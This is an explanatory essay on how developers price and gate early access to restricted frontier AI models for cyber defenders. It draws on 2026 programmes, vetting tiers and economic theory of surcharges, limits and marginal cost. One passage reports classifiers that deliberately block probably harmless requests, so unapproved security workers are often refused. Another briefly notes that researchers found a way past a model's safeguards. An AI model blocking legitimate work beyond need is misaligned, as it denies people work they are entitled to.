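# Pricing and access fees for early access to dangerous frontier AI systems

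## Restricted early access to dangerous AI models

Companies that develop artificial intelligence usually sell a new model to anyone who will pay. In 2026 the leading American developers judged some of their strongest models too dangerous to release to everyone. They gave selected people, mostly those who defend software and infrastructure against attack, early access, which means use of a model before its general release or instead of one. The developers charge them much as they charge ordinary customers, by the amount of text the model reads and writes, and give some of them a free allowance. Before these arrangements, there was little practical urgency to decide whether defenders should pay at all and what a fair charge would cover.

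On April 7, 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it would keep its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, off general sale and offer it to organisations that look after critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven partners, among them Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations. Participants were to search their own systems and open-source code for weaknesses and fix what they found. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay a published price.

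Over the preceding few weeks, the model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 16 years in FFmpeg, a program many products use to play video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Another, 27 years old, let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, just by connecting to it. The model also chained together several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. Maintainers have patched all of these. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, notes that some people took the whole episode for a publicity stunt. The patches make it hard to explain the episode as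 publicity alone, though the company may also have welcomed the attention.

### Why the same model is dangerous and useful

Developers worry most about cyberattacks and biological weapons. A model that finds and exploits software flaws makes cyberattacks cheaper and lets less skilled people carry them out. A model with deep knowledge of biology might help someone make a weapon. When Anthropic launched the successor model, Claude Mythos 5, in June, it described a test on adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use to carry genetic material into the body. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Anthropic had not trained them for this, yet they beat specialised protein models. This skill is useful to gene-therapy laboratories, but it might also help someone design a dangerous virus.

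Anthropic measures the danger as *uplift*, meaning help toward serious harm that a malicious person could not have got from another source, such as a search engine. The case for restricting a particular model therefore weakens as rivals catch up, because the restriction protects less, even though the world is no safer and the model itself may not have changed.

Attackers and defenders ask AI models for the same things. "Find vulnerabilities in my code" may come from a maintainer who wants to fix the code or from someone planning a break-in, and the useful answer to both is the same list of flaws. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses this example to explain why filters on requests get in the way of honest work. A filter can only check the wording of a request, so a developer that wants to know its purpose has to check the person making it.

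How much a defender loses without that check depends on the work. OpenAI tested models on advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or developing a chain of exploits (working attacks on flaws). Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with its ordinary safeguards on, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only approved users may run, completed 95%. But the test covers the riskiest end of security work. Anthropic tells its customers that the generally available models are enough for reviewing code, patching known problems and sorting security alerts.

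The argument for giving defenders early access is that it lets them fix flaws before attackers find them. An attacker gains little from discovering a flaw after the maintainer has repaired it and users have installed the repair. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* calls this advantage a head start, and the company's later *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a window for finding and fixing flaws before similar models went on general sale or reached malicious actors.

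Early access to Mythos Preview offered only a short head start. On June 26, eleven weeks after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into working attacks, while writing about a third as much text. Sol went on general sale in July, with safeguards. Repairs also lag behind discoveries. The open-source project described in OpenAI's *Daybreak* has found 1,885 issues in 65 pieces of software and produced 661 patches, of which maintainers have accepted 458. Some of the remaining issues may be false alarms, so the true backlog is probably smaller than these numbers suggest, but a defender who starts three months late loses time that is hard to recover. An access fee that causes such a delay therefore does more damage than the same fee on an ordinary product.

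### Restricted models and general models with safeguards

A restricted model can be the same model the public uses. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together, and both run on the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, has classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests and attempts to get round the rules. When a classifier detects a request about cyberattacks, or about most of biology and chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is notified. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in under 5% of sessions. In the rest, Fable customers have the same abilities as Mythos customers, and at launch Anthropic charged both the same price. Approved defenders using Mythos also have permission to make requests that Fable would redirect to the weaker model.

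OpenAI provides restricted access both by removing a general model's filters for approved users and by training separate security models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. The distinction matters for pricing because use by the general public does not help justify the costs of a separately trained model.

Safeguards on the public version hinder people outside the approved group. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones slip through. It calls this a safety margin, and made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than for any earlier model. Security workers without approval often have requests blocked for this reason.

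### From application to bill

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is an example of vetted access as of the start of December 2026. An administrator applies for the whole organisation through an online portal and supplies its legal name, address and registration number. An individual, such as a volunteer who maintains open-source software, shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Applicants describe their security work and attest to their own security precautions, since a stolen account would give access to someone unvetted. Even at the lowest level, they must use multi-factor login and replace their access keys at least every seven days. Riskier permissions require more evidence, including background checks on staff, and Anthropic reviews applications for the highest level together with the US government. It aims to decide the simplest applications in two days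 and those for the next level in two weeks, although heavy demand has slowed the latter.

The contract then limits what an approved user may do. Approval covers only work on the organisation's own systems, so a security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate permission for each service it offers. OpenAI forbids customers from reselling or passing on access, and warns that neither a purchase nor a commercial agreement guarantees approval. Anthropic excludes people on the free plan from its programme, so vetting alone does not secure access there.

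Approved users send text to servers run by the developer or a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft and get the model's answer back over the network. They never receive a copy of the model. Software usually connects through an API, which lets one program call another. Even after approval, OpenAI keeps the reduced safeguards off until an administrator enables them and the user selects them, which keeps the dangerous setting away from staff who don't need it.

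Business customers of Claude Security, a scanning product, have had indirect access to Mythos 5 since August. They can run the model over their own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they cannot instruct it to write an attack. Anthropic regards this as much safer than direct access because a malicious customer cannot steer the model.

Because every request passes through those servers, the developer can monitor how customers use the model. Anthropic keeps the traffic of its Mythos models for 30 days by default. Automated systems flag suspicious use, people review the flags, and Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. OpenAI's filters for GPT-5.6 can pause an answer partway through while a larger model checks the conversation to determine whether to release the answer.

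The servers also meter use, and developers bill for it by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. They publish a list price per million tokens, which is higher for writing than for reading. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. A scan that read 40 million tokens of code and wrote 2 million tokens of analysis would therefore cost $1,250, with $1,000 for reading and $250 for writing. A usage credit is an allowance of free use valued at list price, so a $1,250 credit would cover that scan regardless of what it cost Anthropic to run.

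### Restricted releases in 2026

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, in stages because it was concerned that people would use it for disinformation. The restrictions of 2026 also began at OpenAI, which on February 5 opened Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot that relaxed safeguards for people who had proved their identity. In April it set out to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer legitimate security requests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

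Project Glasswing started that same month with about 50 participants. On June 2, Anthropic added 150 more, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). On the same day, President Trump signed an executive order that directed federal agencies to set up a scheme for developers to voluntarily submit powerful models for government inspection up to 30 days before wider release.

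Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department imposed a mandatory restriction. It ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including its own staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had launched on June 9. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the evidence did not justify a recall. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's tests showed that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, so the gap in Fable's safeguards had given attackers very little uplift.

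On June 26, the US government allowed some American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 again. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts their number at about 100. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Fortune (2026) reported the return of Fable 5 to customers worldwide, which Anthropic dates to July 1.

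OpenAI's experience was similar but milder. At the government's request, it first released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Quartz (2026) reported that there were roughly 20 partners and that the general release followed on July 9, after the administration had approved it. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes critics who saw the arrangement as an informal licensing system.

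Both companies then turned their temporary arrangements into lasting ones. OpenAI had already grouped its security work under the name Daybreak, and in June it released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to trusted defenders. In August it delayed a forthcoming model, Astra, which had reached critical hacking ability in safety tests. Days later it divided Daybreak into two access tiers, Blue and Red, each a class of approved users with its own permissions and conditions. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes this sequence. Anthropic adopted three tiers on October 6 and moved the Glasswing members into the highest.

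On November 5, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a model for finding exploitable flaws and developing repairs. OpenAI rated it "Critical", the top of its own risk scale, and offered it first to selected Red customers, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reported. As of December, organisations in the Red tier still need a further approval to use it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two separate programmes through which vetted cyber defenders and life scientists apply for access, while everyone else can use Fable 5.2, the same model with safeguards. Restricted models, which looked like a stopgap in April, had become regular products alongside public ones by December, so their pricing is now an ongoing question too.

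### Whose costs, and whose benefits

A developer's fixed costs do not depend on how many people use the model. Training is one example, and safety testing is another. Before the June preview, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated attacks against GPT-5.6's safeguards, which would have cost the same for 20 customers or 20 million. Marginal cost is the extra cost of serving one more unit of use, such as the processor time and electricity needed when a hospital scans its software one more time. Vetting falls between the two because the developer spends staff time checking each hospital once, however many scans it later runs.

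Scanning for a defender also has an opportunity cost when processors are scarce. Anthropic at first included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks because it had limited capacity and could not predict demand. At such times, a defender's scan may displace another customer's work, and the opportunity cost is the value of that work.

Other effects fall on third parties and don't appear in the developer's or the customer's accounts. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find a serious flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and Google fixed it. Chrome users received an external benefit, because they are safer but paid nothing for the search. If an intruder stole an approved user's login and used the model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients would bear an external cost.

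Pricing early access requires deciding who pays, what the fee is for, how much to charge, and who has the authority to make these choices. The defender is the obvious candidate to pay, but the developer could absorb the cost, or a government could pay on behalf of the people whom the patches protect. An access fee buys permission to use the model, whatever the user does with the results. A usage fee rises with the amount of use, as a price per token does. A commercial-use fee applies only when the user sells or profits from something the model helped to make, such as a drug or a security product. The amount could cover only marginal cost, include a share of the fixed costs, or be as high as buyers will pay. In 2026 the developers set the prices, and the US government helped to choose the customers.

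## Can a price keep dangerous users out?

A developer could charge so much for a restricted model that few people apply. A high price selects the people who want the model most and can afford it, and some of them may be criminals. Vetting instead selects users by their identity, purpose and security.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a scheme that does not use price to control access. Anyone could use the weakest models anonymously. People who needed stronger ones for research would register and identify themselves. The most capable models would be open only to vetted organisations with a legitimate need, through a hosted service whose operator records every use and can cut a user off. Toh and Jain want public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to run the scheme.

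Vetting can also miss some users. An opinion article in TechRadar points out that a waiting list determines who joins a programme, but contractors, support staff and partner firms may then reach the model through an approved customer. A high price would not identify those people either.

### The argument for charging for harm

A century ago, in *The Economics of Welfare*, the British economist Arthur Pigou studied transactions that hurt people outside them. When alcohol is sold, for example, drinkers and brewers both gain, but the public pays for extra police and prisons. Pigou thought these costs should count against the trade. Most countries put special taxes on alcohol. Economists now call a charge equal to the harm done to outsiders a Pigouvian tax.

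The argument has four premises when applied to a restricted model. Misuse harms people who are neither buyer nor seller. The seller can estimate the expected harm of a use, which is the chance of harm multiplied by its size. Adding that amount to the price makes the buyer bear it. The buyer will then give up any use worth less to them than the full price, so fewer harmful uses occur.

Suppose a task costs $1,000 to serve and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $5 million of damage. The expected harm is $5,000, so the full price is $6,000. A buyer who values the task at $4,000 would buy it at $1,000 but not at $6,000. That buyer loses a gain of $3,000, while outsiders avoid an expected loss of $5,000. A charge equal to the expected harm deters only tasks that are expected to do more harm than good.

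The first premise is true but incomplete, because a defender who repairs widely used software benefits outsiders. Pigou also covered this case, using the example of lighthouses. Private investors build too few of them because ships can benefit without paying a toll, and the remedy is a subsidy. By the same reasoning, an attacker should pay more than the marginal cost of the tokens and a defender should pay less.

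The second premise is much weaker. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) notes that regulators often struggle to estimate external costs, and that a tax on a poor proxy for the harm leaves some harmful activity too cheap and makes some useful activity too expensive. Tokens are a poor proxy for danger because a defender may need 40 million of them to scan a large program, while an attacker who already knows of a flaw may need only a few thousand to finish a working attack. Tokens are a better basis for the point-of-sale surcharge that *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes to make up for the tax revenue and living standards that automation may erode. Those losses plausibly grow with the amount of work that AI does, which tokens roughly measure.

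The third premise also faces a moral objection. Faivre and Cen report the criticism that firms may treat a corrective tax as a fee and continue the activity while it stays profitable. This may be acceptable for a factory that emits some smoke, since the factory makes something useful and the aim is to reduce the smoke. Few people would accept it for an attack on a hospital, whatever the attacker paid. The surcharge also doesn't compensate the hospital if the seller keeps it.

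### One price for attackers and defenders

Even a seller who knew the average harm exactly could not tell how much harm to expect from a particular use. Maintainers and intruders send the same requests, so both pay the same price. Pigou rejected a tax on all income from foreign investment for a similar reason. Some writers had wanted the tax because some foreign investments helped to cause wars, but he objected that only some of the investments did any harm.

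A single price can shut out a legitimate user without deterring a criminal. In an invented example, a task requires a model to write 10 million tokens. A criminal expects to make $50,000 from it by extortion. A small water utility wants the same task done to find flaws in its own control software, and can spend $500. The example leaves out the cost of the text that the model reads.

| Price per million tokens written | Cost of the task | Water utility | Criminal |
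|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $400 | Buys | Buys and keeps $49,600 |
| $125 | $1,250 | Cannot pay | Buys and keeps $48,750 |
| $1,000 | $10,000 | Cannot pay | Buys and keeps $40,000 |
| $6,000 | $60,000 | Cannot pay | Gives up |

The utility stops buying above $50 per million tokens and the criminal only above $5,000, so any price in between keeps out the defender but not the attacker. Mythos Preview's list price, the $125 in the second row, would exclude this utility unless it had a usage credit. Anthropic would have had to charge more than 40 times as much to deter the criminal.

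Changing the form of the charge does not help, because the criminal can still pay a hundred times as much as the utility. With a fixed access fee, the utility would drop out above $500 and the criminal above $50,000. If a more efficient model did the job with a third of the text, their limits would be $150 and $15,000 per million tokens. The example also overstates how well a price would work, because it assumes that criminals pay their own bills. A thief using a stolen login pays nothing, and a foreign intelligence service isn't looking for a profit.

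Kang (2026) proves in *Prices vs. Quantities* that when payment depends only on how much a customer uses, no schedule of prices, however complicated, can sort customers by the harm they cause. Two customers who want the same amount of use and value it equally will pick the same item from any list of discounts and minimum purchases, even if one runs a hospital and the other plans to extort it. This is because the harm to outsiders does not affect what either customer gets for the money. A developer could do better by charging according to identity and purpose, but would first have to vet customers to establish both.

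If everyone must pay the same price, there is still a best surcharge, though it may be surprisingly low. Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, showed that it is an average of the harms that different users cause, weighted by how much each of them cuts back when the price rises. For two groups, where h is the harm per unit of use and r is the cut in use when the price goes up by a dollar, the surcharge is:

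(r₁h₁ + r₂h₂) / (r₁ + r₂)

Suppose attackers and defenders each use half of the tokens. A million tokens do $300 of expected harm when attackers use them and $50 of good to outsiders when defenders do, so the simple average is $125 of harm. Suppose also that defenders, who have tight budgets, cut back nine times as much as attackers when the price rises. Weighted by these cutbacks, the average harm is a tenth of $300 minus nine tenths of $50, or minus $15. The best single price is therefore $15 per million tokens below marginal cost, whereas the simple average would suggest a $125 surcharge.

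Diamond's simple formula assumes that one group's demand does not depend on what the other group does. *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing*, a set of course notes by Struyven (2012), describes a case where it does. If the dirtiest drivers ignore a toll but hate traffic jams, a toll that keeps other drivers off the road will attract the dirtiest ones. Similarly, if a high price stops defenders from repairing software flaws, attackers could have more to exploit and therefore more reason to pay.

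Fuel taxes give some idea of how limited a uniform access fee would be. Drivers all pay the same tax per litre, though some cars pollute far more per litre than others. Knittel and Sandler (2018), in *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation*, estimated that even the best uniform tax on petrol would remove less than a third of the welfare loss from that pollution. A uniform charge would probably work less well for a restricted model. Every petrol car pollutes, so a fuel tax at least gives every driver a reason to pollute less, whereas a surcharge on a security model also discourages work that protects people.

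### Small charges, deposits and insurance

A price discourages abuse that earns very little each time. Suppose a fraudster uses a model to write personal messages of 500 tokens each and expects to make one cent per message. At $125 per million tokens, each message costs just over six cents, so the fraud loses money. But any price above $20 per million tokens would also make the fraud unprofitable, and developers don't need a special surcharge for dangerous models to charge that much. These fraudsters can also use cheaper public models. Developers restrict models because of a small number of very damaging uses, and the people behind those can usually afford the tokens.

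Payment also leaves a record. A bank account or company card helps a developer confirm who a customer is, link one person's accounts and give investigators a lead after an attack. This is a good reason to require a payment method but not to set a high price, since a one-dollar charge leaves the same record as a thousand-dollar charge. The record adds little where the developer already checks identity documents, as Anthropic does, and criminals can pay with stolen cards.

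A deposit is more promising because an honest user gets it back. If the user misused the model, the developer would keep the deposit or pass it to the victims. The criminal in the example would clear $48,750 after paying $1,250 for tokens. With an even chance of getting caught, a deposit above $97,500 would make the plan unprofitable. With a one-in-ten chance, the deposit would have to exceed $487,500. A low chance is realistic because attacks may come to light months later and investigators often cannot trace them to a particular model.

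Few small defenders have that much money to set aside. If the water utility borrowed $97,500 at 5% interest, it would pay $4,875 a year, almost ten times its budget for the task. An insurer could guarantee the deposit instead. If the insurer estimated a one-in-a-thousand chance that the utility would lose it, the fair premium would be about $98, plus the insurer's expenses. Unlike a price per token, this premium varies with risk, but only because the insurer has looked into the utility's security and purpose. Insurance therefore can't replace vetting, and a criminal who fooled the insurer would pay the same low premium.

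Insurance is better suited to preventing carelessness than crime. An approved hospital that lets an intruder steal its login doesn't intend harm, and a lower premium for better login protection would give it a reason to take care. Pigou described a charge of this kind in Britain's National Insurance Act. When a district had unusually high rates of sickness, the Act allowed the extra expense to be charged to employers, local authorities or water companies whose neglect had caused it. Because the charge required proof of neglect, careful employers did not pay for careless ones. However, deposits and insurance cover only as much as the user or insurer can pay, which would be a small share of the damage from a failed power grid or an engineered virus.

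A surcharge could also raise money for oversight, even if it deterred nobody. Faivre and Cen consider this one of the main reasons to tax AI, though they warn that the revenue reaches the people harmed only if the law sets it aside for them. But a surcharge on approved users would take that money from defenders, whose work already benefits the public. A broader tax could pay for the same oversight without discouraging them in particular.

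### Prices against limits

A regulator who cannot set the right price could instead limit the harmful activity directly. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the American economist Martin Weitzman worked out when each method does better. With perfect knowledge the two are equivalent, because for every limit there is a price that produces the same result. They differ when the regulator is unsure what compliance will cost. A fixed price then caps what anyone will spend to avoid another unit of harm, but the regulator cannot tell how much harm will remain. If the regulator fixes the amount of harm instead, the cost of meeting that limit is uncertain.

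Weitzman wrote about desirable things, so pollution becomes clean air in his analysis, and misuse of a model becomes misuse avoided. His measure of how much better a price performs than a limit is:

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2(C″)²

Here σ² is the uncertainty about the cost of avoiding one more unit of misuse, and C″ is how steeply that cost rises as users avoid more. B″ is how quickly the benefit of avoiding one more unit changes, and it is negative because that benefit falls as less misuse remains. A price is better than a limit when Δ is positive and worse when Δ is negative. For example, suppose σ² is 4 and C″ is 1. If the benefit changes slowly, with B″ at −0.5, Δ is 1 and the regulator should use a price. If it changes sharply, with B″ at −3, Δ is −4 and the regulator should use a limit.

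Mass fraud resembles the first case. The thousandth fraudulent message does about as much harm as the first, so a few more or fewer make little difference, and a price works well enough. Catastrophic misuse resembles the second. If one successful attack could kill thousands of people, the regulator cannot risk setting the price slightly too low and finding out afterwards. Weitzman concludes that in emergencies "it doesn't pay to 'fool around' with prices". His example is a rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price for flights would be the efficient way to hire planes, but too few might come, so it is better to order the number needed.

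Weitzman's formula assumes that the cost of compliance and the benefit from it are unrelated. A footnote in his paper adds that if they rise together, limits gain a further advantage over a price, because under a price the people with the highest compliance costs comply least, even though their compliance matters most. Attackers fit this case particularly well, because an extortionist with a lucrative target gives up more than anyone else by staying away from the model, and the public gains more than usual if he does.

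Weitzman also notes that charging for something requires measuring it. An inspector can hardly measure how much pollution seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine, but can easily check whether the mine has installed the required equipment. Similarly, developers cannot count attacks reliably enough to bill for them, but they can check a customer's security precautions.

The case for limits has weaknesses. The formula is an approximation that holds when uncertainty is small, so it can't be used to calculate anything about catastrophes, and the argument there relies more on the rescue example. A limit also gives certainty only if people obey it. A developer can fix the number of approved accounts, but intruders may steal one, and the developer can't directly control the number of attacks.

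Weitzman compared one fixed price with one fixed limit, and the legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell later replied that a more elaborate price schedule can work better than a limit. In response, Kang allows the regulator to use any price schedule but assumes that it knows only the average harm and the pattern of demand. The regulator chooses the policy with the best result in the worst case. If the keenest buyers do the least harm, that policy is a uniform tax equal to the average harm. If they do the most harm, or if the regulator doesn't know how much harm they do, it is a cap on each person's use with no surcharge below the cap, as in laws that allow each person to buy one gun a month.

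Nobody knows which pattern holds for restricted models. Keen buyers include banks, which do little harm, and extortionists, who do a great deal. By Kang's reasoning, this uncertainty favours a cap. That reasoning is cautious because it plans for the worst case, but a single cap for everybody would stop a browser maker from scanning its millions of lines of code. A developer that vets its users has information that Kang's regulator lacks, so it can avoid this problem by setting permissions and limits to suit each user's work.

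Prices do have an advantage once dangerous users have been excluded. Weitzman found that prices work better when many independent producers face different costs, because those who can act most cheaply do the most. A hundred approved defenders differ in much the same way, and each knows better than the developer which scans are worth running. A moderate usage fee gives them a reason to skip the least useful ones. The developer can therefore use limits to decide who may do what, and a price to discourage waste among the users it admits.

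### What differential access implies for price

Some security researchers have proposed differential access, a strategy of arranging access to AI so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. Its three approaches, for increasingly dangerous models, are Promote Access, Manage Access and Deny by Default. The strategy favours defenders who can use the model securely and whose work matters most to other people. Even under Deny by Default, developers should look for ways to help some defenders. How much developers should charge depends on the approach.

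Promote Access is for models with relatively modest abilities. The developer releases them openly, or encourages defenders to adopt them through early access, partnerships and financial incentives. The price should be low, and some defenders could be paid to use the models, as with Pigou's bounty. The main danger is that hospitals and utilities will not adopt the tools, and a surcharge would make adoption less likely.

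Manage Access is for models dangerous enough to require checks on customers and detailed control over what each may do. Makers of operating systems and security products might get nearly full use of the model, smaller security firms a more limited version, and the public a version with strong safeguards. Advocates worry that this approach will widen the gap between rich and poor defenders. Developers would widen it further by selling the higher tiers to whoever could afford them. Assigning tiers by vetting and then charging an ordinary usage fee is more consistent with the approach.

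Under Deny by Default, only a few defenders may use the most dangerous models, such as one that gives ordinary criminals the abilities of a national intelligence agency. No payment should buy access at this level, because one mistake could do far more damage than any customer's payment would cover. Other organisations can still benefit if the operator, which might be a government, runs the model itself to test their defences. A water utility, for example, would receive a list of weaknesses to fix without getting access to the model. Someone would still have to pay for the testing, and public funding is a natural choice where a failure would hurt the public.

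Differential access suggests one reason why a high price might improve safety. Organisations with large budgets often have better security, so a customer that can pay a high price may be less likely to have its login stolen. But a developer can check login protection and staff training directly instead of guessing from a budget. Judging by budget would also admit wealthy companies with careless staff and exclude skilled volunteers who maintain open-source software.

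### Vetted users who cannot pay

Charging for access adds no useful screening after vetting. The developer has decided that the applicant's purpose and security are acceptable, so turning them away for lack of money makes nobody safer and leaves flaws unrepaired. The remaining reason to charge is that computing power is scarce and costs money.

Weitzman's later paper, *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity*, compares two ways to distribute a scarce good to the people who need it most: selling it at the price that clears the market and giving everyone an equal share. Selling works better when people's needs differ widely, because those with greater needs buy more. Rationing works better when incomes differ widely, because if the good were sold, the rich would buy more regardless of need. His test uses the variance of demand, a measure of how much purchases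 differ from one buyer to another. A price does better only if the variance among buyers with equal incomes is more than half of the variance among all buyers. For example, if the variance were 4 among buyers with equal incomes and 20 among all buyers, rationing would clearly do better, because 4 is well below half of 20.

Those seeking access range from Apple and JPMorganChase to open-source volunteers, so differences in demand probably reflect budgets more than needs, which favours rationing. Equal shares would be wasteful, however, since a browser needs far more scanning than a small program with few users. Weitzman's planner must choose between a price and equal shares because he cannot tell people's needs apart, but developers can ask applicants what software they protect and how many people depend on it, then divide scarce capacity accordingly. Letting recipients sell their rations,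 as economists often suggest, won't work here because the buyer would get the model without being vetted.

OpenAI has endorsed the principle, at least in public. In April 2026 it opened its programme for cyber defenders to vetted government bodies at every level, down to local offices. Gold's CNN report, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, quotes Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, as saying that OpenAI must not reserve these tools for the biggest companies "that can afford to pay for it". But OpenAI also gains customers from wider access, and a town council that is allowed to apply may still have to pay.

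A developer should therefore not refuse a vetted user access solely for lack of money, but no one is entitled to unlimited free use. Suppose the water utility's task costs $1,250 to run, the utility can pay $500, and the repairs would spare its residents an expected $5,000 of harm. The task is worth doing, and the developer, a government or another funder should cover the missing $750 (a later section compares the ways to do this). If the task were worth only $500 to the utility and $200 to its residents, its cost would exceed its total benefit of $700. The developer could then reasonably decline to run it at a discount, while keeping the utility's access open for more valuable work.

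## What it costs to serve one more user

Once vetting has determined who may use a restricted model, the remaining reason to charge is the cost of serving them. Serving one more user of ordinary software costs almost nothing, and economists have debated how to price goods with this property since before computers existed. If a restricted model is similar, the right price for a vetted defender could be close to zero.

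### The case for charging marginal cost

Once a company has written a program, it can supply another person for the cost of a download, and existing users lose nothing. Suppose the program is priced at $50 and a hospital would get $30 of value from it. The hospital doesn't buy it, so it misses out on that value, and neither the company nor any other customer gains. This happens at any price above the cost of the download, as long as some people value the program at less than the price but more than that cost.

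The American economist Harold Hotelling made the argument for bridges, railways and electricity in *The General Welfare in Relation to Problems of Taxation and of Railway and Utility Rates* (1938). Once a bridge stands, another crossing costs next to nothing, so a toll only turns away people who would have benefited. Hotelling concluded that such services should charge their marginal cost and that the government should pay the fixed cost from taxes, such as those on incomes, inheritances and land values. He considered a bridge worth building if the people who gained from it could, in principle, have paid for it and still been better off. He made an exception for facilities that were already full, where he wanted a charge similar to rent so that the space would go to those who could make the best use of it.

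Hotelling needed taxes because a company that charges only marginal cost never recovers its fixed costs. The price at which it breaks even is:

p = c + F/q

Here p is the price of one unit, c is the marginal cost, F is the fixed cost and q is the number of units sold. If F is $10 million and the company sells a million units, the fixed cost adds $10 per unit, whatever the marginal cost is.

| Marginal cost | Break-even price | Share of the price that pays for fixed cost |
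|---|---|---|
| $40 | $50 | 20% |
| $10 | $20 | 50% |
| $1 | $11 | 91% |
| $0.01 | $10.01 | 99.9% |

As c approaches zero, the price approaches F/q, which is $10 here. A customer who values a unit at $5 should not get one if it costs $40 to provide. If it costs one cent, the same customer should get one but won't pay the $10.01 price, so $4.99 of benefit is lost.

The number of units sold also depends on the price. Suppose 10,000 people want a program that costs nothing to copy, and the values they place on it are spread evenly from zero to $100. The company has to recover $160,000. That is $16 per person, but at $16 only 8,400 people buy, and the company falls short. The lowest price that breaks even is $20, which 8,000 people pay. The other 2,000 go without, although copies for them would have cost nothing to make and been worth $20,000 to them in total.

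### Who then pays the fixed cost

Ronald Coase, a British economist, replied to Hotelling and his followers in *The Marginal Cost Controversy* (1946). He agreed that customers should pay the marginal cost of each extra unit, but disagreed that taxpayers should cover the rest. In his example, a carrier brings goods from a central market to the only customer on a road, and the trip costs the same whatever the load.

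Say the trip costs $100 and each item costs $2 at the market. A customer who buys 20 items at average cost pays $7 for each, and will turn down another item worth $5 to them although it would cost only $2 to supply. Under Hotelling's rule, the customer pays $2 an item and taxpayers pay for the trip. Coase proposed charging the customer $100 for the trip and $2 for each item. The customer then buys every item worth more than $2 to them, and nobody else pays.

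Coase thought the subsidy would destroy useful information. If customers never face the full cost, nobody finds out whether they would have paid it, and a government that builds the wrong bridges can't learn of its mistake from the market. He also noted that the subsidy takes money from people who don't use the service and gives it to people who do. The taxes that fund it also do harm, for example by discouraging work, so they may only move the waste somewhere else.

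For early access, Coase's scheme would mean an access fee plus a usage fee set at marginal cost. The scheme works well for the carrier because one customer caused the whole cost of the trip, but training a model serves all its users at once. If 1,000 approved users split a $10 million training cost equally, each would owe $10,000, and the small water utility with $500 to spend would leave. Training would still cost the same, so the other users would owe more.

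The market test is also less informative for defensive work, because the price a defender will pay doesn't include the benefit to everyone else the repairs protect. A security model could therefore fail the test and still be worth training. Coase's objection about who gains from the subsidy is stronger. If taxpayers covered the fixed costs for all approved users, some of the money would go to Apple and JPMorganChase, which can afford to pay.

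Much also depends on whether there is a separate fixed cost to recover. Mythos 5 and the public Fable 5 are the same underlying model, so ordinary customers already help to pay for its training. A security model such as GPT-5.6-Cyber has extra training costs of its own. (The next section deals with rules about which costs a charge may include.)

### What Anthropic spends on serving customers

Hotelling's argument is strongest when c is close to zero. Some public evidence on this came on October 26, 2026, when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the American securities regulator in order to sell shares to the public. OpenAI has filed confidentially, so there are no comparable figures for its models. The numbers below come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, except the serving cost per dollar, which is calculated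 from them.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Cost of serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Serving cost per dollar of revenue | 88 cents | 15 cents |
| All computing and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

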